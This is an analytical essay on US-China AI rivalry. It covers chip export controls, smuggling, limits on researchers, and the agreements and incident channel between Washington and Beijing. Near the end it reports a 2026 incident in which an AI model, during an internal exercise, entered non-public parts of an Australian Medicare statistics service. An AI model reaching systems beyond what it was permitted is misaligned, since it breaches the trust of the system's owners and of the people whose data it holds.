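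A country could make up for small sites by having many of them, but Huawei's total chip production is also small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It puts Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. The company has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and if it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

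Money may explain part of the difference. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Chinese companies would therefore own fewer chips even in a free market. But they would probably budget more for chips if they could order the best ones. The memory shortage is harder to explain by spending, because Huawei has customers waiting and cannot get enough parts.

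### Why a small gap between models does not show failure

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from general benchmarks that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap for open-weight models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. A witness at a congressional hearing put China about seven months behind overall, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*.

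The gap between US and Chinese models does not show whether the controls worked unless we can estimate how large it would have been without them. If Chinese models trail by five months, the controls could have caused all of that delay or none of it. Some critics nevertheless conclude that the controls have failed. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* describes countries separated by mere months as being "for all practical purposes in a dead heat". That may be a fair description of the race, but it does not measure the effect of the controls.

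Simple arithmetic also suggests that a large gap in computing power should produce a fairly small gap in time. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. If the amount required halves every H months, a lab with 1/R of the leader's computing power reaches the leader's present level after

H × log₂(R) months

The formula assumes that the lab's computing power stays constant and that the lab learns nothing from the leader's models. In practice, the lab shortens the delay by expanding its own data centres and distilling the leader's models.

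| Leader's computing power relative to follower's | Delay if the requirement halves every 3 months | Delay if it halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 10 months |
| 6 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 12 times | 11 months | 22 months |

Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Doubling the gap in computing power therefore adds only the time it takes for that requirement to halve, much as tightening a travel ban delays an outbreak by only a few more days. This limits what the controls can achieve, as Chatham House argues with the example of DeepSeek, but they still cause some delay.

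Computing power also lets a country run more copies of its models, which rankings of the best models don't measure. If two countries have equally good models but one can run six times as many copies, that country is stronger. The extra capacity matters for companies that want millions of customers, researchers who want to try many experiments at once, and an army or hacking unit that wants thousands of agents working in parallel.

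### Smuggled and rented chips

The controls have also leaked, so the present gap is a poor guide to what strict enforcement would do. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a difference this large is consistent with smuggling. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) found other routes in Chinese government records, including purchases by universities.

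Estimates of the total are higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about five times what Horinger's main buildings can supply. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. The US government did not add it to the list of companies that need special licences until 23 November 2026, after officials had delayed for months.

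If Grunewald is right, closing both routes would roughly halve the computing power available to Chinese companies. By the formula above, their models would then fall a further three to six months behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar expectation, that the gap may grow to as much as nine months. American labs were making distillation harder in the same weeks, so a wider gap would not be due to the controls alone.

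### Would tighter controls make China catch up sooner?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls will speed up China's effort to make its own chips, and that selling to China keeps it dependent. Forecasts in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, help show how much it matters whether he is right. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total Chinese firms could use, at home or abroad, under a policy of regulated access, in which Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, and under strict enforcement without H200 sales.

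| American advantage in 2030 | Regulated access | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| China's chip production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger advantage in each row. But if strict enforcement causes Chinese production to grow quickly, the right comparison is between slow growth with access and fast growth without it. The advantage is 5 times in both cases, so strict enforcement would have gained Washington nothing by 2030, despite its costs. It would still help earlier, because Rhodium expects it to double the advantage in 2027, from 6 to 12 times. Someone who thinks the next two years will decide the race can therefore accept Huang's argument and still favour the controls.

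China's response to the H200 offers some evidence against Huang. If Beijing wanted to stay dependent on American chips, it would have welcomed the H200. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese officials instead discouraged companies from buying it, as they had with the H20, and that Nvidia's forecast for early 2026 assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips in China. Chinese companies kept smuggling and renting better chips, so they still wanted American hardware, but their government had decided to protect Huawei's market even when Washington offered to sell.

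Huang's supporters can reply that Beijing behaves this way because of the controls. Chinese buyers know that Washington may grant a licence one year and withdraw it the next. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41 per cent, according to Mills. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, warns that once customers and programmers have settled on Chinese chips, Nvidia could be shut out of the market even if the controls end. China was already trying to build up its chip industry before the controls, and set up a national fund for it in 2014. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy inferior chips from Huawei and help it improve them, which the fund had struggled to do.

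### Losses for American suppliers

The most careful study of the costs, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to stop dealing with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. Their shares lost about $130 billion in value relative to the market, and their profits, bank loans and employment also fell.

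Share prices reflect what investors expected, and investors may have been too pessimistic or too optimistic. The study also measures companies' losses but cannot measure any gain in security. Still, it shows that a control on one Chinese buyer can have wider economic effects by deterring suppliers from dealing with other Chinese buyers.

The Cairo Review puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. Nvidia's losses are easy to exaggerate, because when customers elsewhere will buy every chip it can make, it can sell a chip barred from China to someone else at about the same price. It lost much more on the H20, which it had designed for China and could not easily sell to others. It took a $4.5 billion charge when Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. Makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed, because China has been one of their largest markets and they would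 struggle to replace its factories as customers.

Frequent policy changes also make investment riskier. A company in Malaysia that built a data centre for Chinese tenants under the old rules now has 90 days to get a licence for them. When it next invests, it will have to allow for the chance that the rules change again.

### China's hold on minerals

China also dominates the supply of some materials. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. It produces nearly all newly mined gallium, which is important for radar and some fast chips.

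The timing of China's restrictions is the best evidence of which ones were retaliation for US controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced its limits on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In late September 2025 Washington extended its controls to companies at least half owned by those on its lists, and ten days later China announced much wider licensing of rare earths. But China imposed its most damaging restrictions in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so they can't be blamed on the chip controls. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week that May because it could not get magnets.

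After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, the two governments suspended several of these measures for about a year. According to Stan, they also had an unwritten bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology limits while China kept exporting the minerals. The remote-access rule strained that bargain days before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end on 27 November 2026, so Beijing could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and promised necessary measures.

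This kind of retaliation can do more harm than the loss of imports. If fear of losing magnets keeps Washington from enforcing its rules against smugglers, the United States still suffers the harm the controls cause, without getting their full effect. Rhodium thinks such a weakly enforced policy is the most likely outcome. The United States and its allies can build their own refineries, just as China is building its own chip industry. Both take years, and each side's embargo gives the other a reason to build faster.

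### Evidence that could settle the matter

The price of chips inside China would be a simple measure of whether the controls work. If a smuggled Nvidia server costs about the same in Shenzhen as in Singapore, Chinese companies can get all they want, but if it costs twice as much, they can't. A premium that rises after each new rule would show that the rule had some effect. Investigators already collect these prices piecemeal, and a regular index would let anyone follow them.

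The November rule also creates a rough experiment. Some Chinese labs relied heavily on chips rented abroad, while others mostly used Huawei's. From early 2027 the renters should lose much of their supply. If the renters' models then fall further behind American models than the other labs' models do, a lack of computing power is holding them back. Comparing Chinese labs with one another would be more informative than comparing China as a whole before and after the rule, because Washington and the American labs moved against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation in the same month (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

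For this, researchers need to know which labs use which chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government lacks this information and should require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. Licences under the new rule could provide some of this information. Chinese labs could provide more by publishing how much computing they used for each model, as DeepSeek did for the model that first made it famous.

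Resolving the dispute over self-reliance requires evidence from inside China's chip industry. Monthly orders from Chinese companies to Huawei and local memory makers since 2022 would show whether demand jumped after each American rule or rose steadily. Spending in related industries that Washington did not restrict, such as the manufacture of older kinds of chips, would help show how much Beijing would have invested without the restrictions.

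## Do limits on researchers weaken the study of risks?

Officials can count and inspect chips at a border, but a researcher can carry knowledge abroad in memory or pass it on in conversation. Governments that worry about this restrict whom researchers work with, what they publish and where they travel. These limits also affect people who study how dangerous technology goes wrong, and other countries may depend on their findings.

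### What the limits guard against

The FBI's director said in January 2022 that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). The Department of Justice (2020) reported that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. AI companies are among the targets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies.

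Much of the concern is about conduct that looks like ordinary science. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, warns of "technology transfer disguised as collaboration". A professor with a US grant might also accept a salary and a laboratory in China without telling the American funder. The funder then can't judge whether the professor has a conflict of interest or whether two governments are paying for the same work. Lauer (2021), in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, wrote that such concealment had led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to make ill-informed decisions and sometimes fund duplicate projects.

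In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative. One of its goals was to pursue "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers drawn into transferring technology, according to a list reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. By one count, prosecutors brought 77 cases. Only a small share included economic espionage charges, and many were about undisclosed Chinese jobs or income.

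The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of its national security cases, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions, but conceded that grouping them under China's name had helped create a perception of bias. He also acknowledged complaints that the grant fraud cases were scaring scientists.

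NIH had begun its own investigations, and in August 2018 it asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign funding. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and contacted the employers of 273. It found at least one serious violation in 86 per cent of those 273 cases, and 122 of the scientists resigned or lost their jobs. Only three cases led to convictions. Concealment was therefore common among the scientists NIH pursued, but a scientist can hide a grant without passing on sensitive knowledge, and the figures don't measure how much of that knowledge left the country.

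### What happened to the scientists' work

Researchers have estimated the effects of these pressures by comparing scientists who had links to China with similar scientists who did not. If the two groups were changing at the same rate before the pressures began, the pressures probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to life scientists in the United States, and *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) to researchers in China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examined students, citations and output. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked grants and changes of topic.

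| Study | Whom it compares | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with co-authors in China; 78,086 with co-authors only in other foreign countries | 2% fewer papers in medical journals and 10% fewer citations |
| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers who often wrote with Americans; others who often wrote with Europeans | 6% fewer citations and about 9% fewer papers in top journals |
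| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese science students; other science students | 15% less likely to enter US doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay after a US degree |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers co-written with Chinese scientists; 13,685 with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less US federal funding a year and larger changes of topic |

For a scientist who publishes six papers a year, a 2 per cent fall means one fewer paper every eight years. The fall in citations is larger but harder to interpret. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016 Chinese teams cited American research less often relative to British research, and that the drop was sharpest for recent, influential work. American scientists with links to China may therefore have lost Chinese readers without doing worse research.

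However, the 12 scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed reported having less NIH money and fewer Chinese students, and several no longer wanted to start projects with Chinese partners. Projects take years to produce papers, so the estimates may understate the eventual loss from those that never start.

Aghion and colleagues roughly calculate that Chinese researchers also lost about 4 per cent of all their papers and about 20 per cent of those in top journals because of the lost collaborations. Even so, China's output of top papers kept rising. Flynn and colleagues found no clear fall in productivity among Chinese researchers who relied on American science, but their data end in 2019, a year after the China Initiative began. If Aghion and colleagues are right, a government that cares mostly about its position relative to rivals might accept the damage to its own research, because more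 Chinese than American researchers depended on these partnerships.

The effects reached many students whom neither prosecutors nor NIH had pursued. Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 fewer Chinese students entered American science doctorates from 2016 to 2019. Many ethnically Chinese students went to other English-speaking countries instead, so the United States lost more than science as a whole did. The decline began before the China Initiative and included ethnically Chinese students from countries other than China, which suggests that students were reacting to hostility as well as to formal rules. Ending a programme may therefore not bring them back.

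Vague rules add to this fear. A letter in *Google "Toaster Laser"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a Norwegian professor who was arrested for letting Iranian doctoral students use a device with possible military applications. The professor was later acquitted, but Norway still tightened its controls on foreign collaboration.

None of these studies counts safety research separately. The study by Jia and colleagues covers scientists who study dangerous outbreaks, but many more who study cancer or diabetes. If biosafety papers made up 1 per cent of all papers and their number fell by half, the total would fall by only 0.5 per cent, so a small average decline could hide a large one in a small field.

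Li and colleagues come closest to showing which work scientists abandon. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the scientists with Chinese links had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Those who stopped were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. Changing topic generally helped scientists keep their funding, but not in the fields where the most people stopped publishing. AI safety may be at risk of similar losses, because it is mostly computer science. But a scientist who gives up a sensitive subject could move into safety work as easily as out of it. Gang Chen of MIT, whose charges prosecutors dropped in January 2022, moved from semiconductors to the study of fluids.

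### An export licence for a virus study

The Dutch government applied export controls directly to research on a biological risk. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team in Rotterdam had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. A US advisory board feared that terrorists could misuse the results and asked the journal *Science* to leave out some details. But health officials in Indonesia, which had once withheld its own samples, and in other countries where the virus was circulating had good reason to want to know which genetic changes to look for. The board accepted a revised paper in March 2012.

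Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law designed for that. As Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains, they turned to EU export controls, reasoning that publication would send sensitive knowledge outside the EU. Those controls exempt basic research. Fouchier claimed the exemption, although at other times he had described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. He at first resisted applying for a licence, but eventually applied under protest because publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison.

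The Dutch government granted the licence in April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), and *Science* published the paper in June. The licence requirement delayed publication by weeks at most. It also did little for security, since Fouchier had already described his main results at a conference and the government let him publish the rest.

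The uncertainty lasted much longer. Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that decision, ruling that the centre had no case because it had received its licence. This left open whether such work counts as basic research, and a Dutch virologist planning a similar study could not know whether the results could be published.

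A review before the experiment would have served both safety and science better. Van der Bruggen (2015) reports in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that the Dutch academy of sciences recommended weighing security, health and scientific benefits together, perhaps through a small permanent board. Scientists could have consulted this board when they applied for funding and again if the results surprised them. The government decided that its export and biosecurity offices already had enough expertise. But an export office usually sees a study when it is ready to leave the country, after the scientists have created whatever is dangerous.

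### Licences for sharing software flaws

The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on hacking tools began as a human rights measure, after it emerged during the Arab Spring that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that Britain and France persuaded the group in 2013 to list tools that work with "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. The list also covered technology for developing such software.

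Security researchers often prove that a software flaw is real by writing code that exploits it. Suppose an engineer in Boston had found a flaw in a German company's software and wanted to send the company a demonstration. Under the rule that the US Commerce Department drafted in 2015, the engineer might have needed an export licence to send it, and perhaps another to show the code to a foreign colleague in the same office. Criminals who knew of the flaw could have kept using it while the company waited for the details.

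Security companies and digital rights groups objected, and the department withdrew the draft. But in 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a Tokyo hacking contest, where researchers disclose flaws to manufacturers, because it was unsure how to comply with Japan's version of the controls.

American negotiators did not get the wording they wanted in 2016 but won three changes in December 2017. The list now covered software designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than anything designed to operate or communicate with it. It exempted updates that a computer's owner had authorised. Most importantly for researchers, it exempted technology that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Governments kept the right to check that exporters were complying, which matters because a seller of spyware could claim to be reporting a flaw.

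A later US rule kept the exemption for vulnerability reports and incident response, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. Hinck cautions that the definition of intrusion software stayed broad, so other legitimate security tools could still need licences. But the amendment met the researchers' main objection while keeping controls on surveillance products. Governments could have avoided most of a four-year dispute by including the exemption in 2013.

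### Limits on AI researchers

Joint work between American and Chinese scientists in critical technologies, including AI, peaked in 2019 and has since fallen, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. The article attributes part of the fall to American security policies, though the pandemic also kept researchers apart. The United States remains China's largest research partner. *Wired* counted 141 papers with authors from both countries among the 5,290 accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. That is about 3 per cent, much the same as in 2024.

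American visa policy has been unpredictable. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August President Trump was saying the country would welcome 600,000 of them. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the visas that technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A student choosing where to do a five-year doctorate has to consider how often these rules change, as well as what they are now. Policy changes can also affect foreign staff already in the country. An export order, for example, cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from two of the company's own models.

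China restricts its researchers more directly. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because officials feared the travelers would reveal secrets. DeepSeek's founder turned down an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

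A technical exchange on safety needs the people who build the models. Travel limits could leave the talks to diplomats, as happened on the Chinese side in 2024. According to a brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomatic engagement, political controls and strict data rules also make foreign researchers wary of committing themselves to China.

Scientific organisations sometimes restrict researchers more than governments require. In 2019 the engineers' association IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision within days, after US officials clarified the law. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced a rule that would have excluded papers from many Chinese institutions under US restrictions. Chinese scientific bodies threatened a boycott, and the organisers quickly narrowed the rule to institutions on a much shorter sanctions list. Organisers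 have little to gain by risking a breach of sanctions law, so governments that want scientists to keep discussing safety need to say plainly what is allowed.

Researchers who never meet can't build personal trust, which can also matter outside research. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that scientists who had worked together across the Iron Curtain later helped their governments with difficult negotiations.

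### Counting safety work separately

Researchers could adapt the existing studies to test whether cutting ties harms safety work more than other work. They would need readers who don't know the authors' countries to sort papers into three categories: safety research, other research, and both. Within each category, they could then compare scientists who had foreign partners with those who did not, before and after a restriction.

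Suppose the scientists with foreign partners publish 10 per cent fewer safety papers than expected and 4 per cent fewer other papers. The restriction has then shifted their work away from safety. If the figures are reversed, safety makes up a larger share of their work, even though they publish fewer safety papers than expected. A supporter of restrictions could accept the second result if the other work was mostly the kind that creates dangers. The recent rise in Chinese papers on frontier AI safety doesn't show whether safety's share grew or shrank unless it is compared with the change in other AI papers.

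Published papers don't show which projects scientists never began. Funding agencies could compare the applications they receive before and after a new rule, and ask scientists which topics they dropped and why. Licensing offices could publish how long they take to decide requests to share a vulnerability or a safety test, and how many they refuse. On the security side, NIH and the Justice Department could report how many of their cases involved the loss of sensitive knowledge and how many involved only missing paperwork.

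## Do export controls help or hinder agreement on AI risks?

Limits on researchers reduce contact between scientists, and export controls may also reduce contact between governments that need to agree on AI risks. Paul Triolo and many Chinese officials expect the controls to make Beijing distrust whatever Washington proposes. McGuire, by contrast, predicts that Beijing will accept limits on its AI only after the controls have left it far behind. Both effects can occur in the same negotiation, making Beijing more willing to accept limits but less trusting of Washington's proposals.

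Suppose an agreement would bring China safety worth 5 points but require limits on its AI that cost it 6. China refuses. If Washington also offers to lift chip controls that cost China 4 points, the agreement brings 9 and looks worthwhile. But China bears the cost of the limits whatever happens, and it gets the benefits only if Washington keeps its word. Write S for the added safety, R for the relief from controls, C for the cost of the limits, and p for the chance that Washington complies. China accepts if

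p × (S + R) > C

With these numbers, p has to exceed two thirds. Export controls create R, but they can also lower p. If Washington refuses to trade the controls away, R is zero, and even with complete trust, China would give up 6 points to gain 5. McGuire's plan would then need another source of R, such as limits on American AI.

### Agreements during the Cold War embargo

Washington and Moscow worked together against several shared dangers while CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc was in force.

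The campaign to eradicate smallpox began in 1958, when Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it to WHO's members. The Soviet Union went on to donate about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine. The United States supplied money and specialists, and an American, Donald Henderson, led WHO's intensified campaign. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. Neither superpower gave up a military advantage, because the vaccine was old technology that both already had. Neither had to rely on the other's reports of the results, since health workers could see whether a district still had cases.

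The campaign to eradicate smallpox did not stop the Soviet Union from developing the virus as a weapon. In 1971, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, and three died. The government did not tell WHO, and a former Soviet official later blamed a weapons test. AI talks that cover only accidents and criminal use could likewise succeed while both sides' armies keep developing AI weapons in secret.

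The United States shared the idea of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union without negotiating. In the early 1960s it began fitting weapons with permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in December 1962, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks. He explained what the locks were for without revealing how to defeat one. The disclosure carried little risk, and any lock that stopped a rogue Soviet officer from firing a weapon made Americans safer. In 1971 the two governments also signed an agreement to warn each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war.

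The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mostly restricted countries that didn't have nuclear weapons. They agreed not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, while the nuclear powers only had to negotiate in good faith about giving up their own. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967 because neither wanted more states to have the bomb. Washington had already dropped a plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the weapons.

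Export controls helped the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty work. Members may sell nuclear fuel and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under international inspection. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers then met in London to agree on stricter common rules. A buyer could satisfy those rules by accepting inspections. CoCom, the Western export control group during the Cold War, restricted sales because the buyer was communist, so the Soviet Union could do little to qualify. The American chip controls on China are more like CoCom's, since a Chinese lab can't qualify for the best chips by passing a safety inspection.

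The Chernobyl disaster led to an agreement within five months. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, which both superpowers signed at once. The negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the agency had issued the year before. The Soviet government had also learned that it could not hide a large accident, so it gave up little by promising to report one. Governments can still break that promise, however. In 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted over Europe, most likely from a Russian plant, and Russia denied being the source.

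After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom's members tightened their embargo by no longer granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, a policy they kept until 1989. This did not prevent the Chernobyl convention or the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It probably didn't produce them either, since neither agreement eased the embargo. Wider sanctions did reduce scientific contact. When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan responded by refusing to renew agreements with Moscow on energy, space and science.

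American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists began working together in 1994 on ways to guard and monitor nuclear material. Suspicions of spying ended the exchange in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Accusations that Chinese AI labs steal from American ones could do similar harm to AI talks, whatever happens to the chip controls.

### American and Chinese talks since 2023

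The United States tightened its chip export controls on 17 October 2023. Two weeks later, it and China were among 28 countries that joined the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI risks. In mid-November, Biden and Xi agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI.

Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week after the US government had cancelled licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. The talks produced no joint statement and no date for another meeting. Chinese complaints about the chip controls were one obstacle, and the subject of the talks was another. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, on which both sides keep secrets.

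Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. It is the two countries' clearest agreement on AI, but neither can check whether the other complies. Even a president who gives the launch order personally might be relying on an AI system's judgement that an attack is under way. The United States tightened its chip controls again 16 days after the statement, and the two governments held no more official AI talks until September 2026.

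At the Beijing summit of May 2026, the United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI, though relations were hardly friendly. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Washington had just imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and that a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers soybeans, beef and Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. Instead, officials made the agreement public. Bessent said the two sides would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and a Chinese spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

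On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing still agreed to the channel within a week.

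The two governments announced the result in separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a communication channel for incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

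Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington's rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions.

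| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That they had discussed AI risks | China protested against the chip controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI would follow | Bessent: it would help keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | White House: both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence" |
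| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Continued work on the relationship as a whole | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions |

Neither government has published a signed agreement on AI from any of these meetings. The Lima commitment and the incident channel appear in both countries' official texts, so each can hold the other to the published wording. If Chinese officials later deny the military commitment, Washington's only evidence of it will be Bessent's recollection.

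Bessent also described the military commitment in two ways. In the interview quoted by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The difference matters because an army might make thousands of small decisions a day, such as whether to shoot down a drone. Even the narrower version needs a definition of human involvement. An officer who approves 100 targets in ten minutes is involved, but has only six seconds on average to judge each one.

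### What the incident channel leaves open

Bessent has said that each government should quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The published texts leave the details open. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who thinks the channel does not yet remove the danger Xiao described, that one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack. The convention that followed Chernobyl shows how much detail a warning system needs.

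| Question | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | US-Chinese AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must a country report? | Accidents at listed kinds of facility whose radiation may cross a border and matter for safety abroad | "Incidents", with no public definition |
| Who sends and receives warnings? | Authorities that each country names, with a contact available at all hours | Not public |
| What goes in the warning? | Time, place, type of accident, likely cause and expected spread | Not public |
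| What happens next? | The country sends updates and answers requests for more information | Not public |

An incident from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the incident until September. If the model had entered a Chinese government network instead, Washington and Beijing could easily have disagreed about whether so little damage called for a warning.

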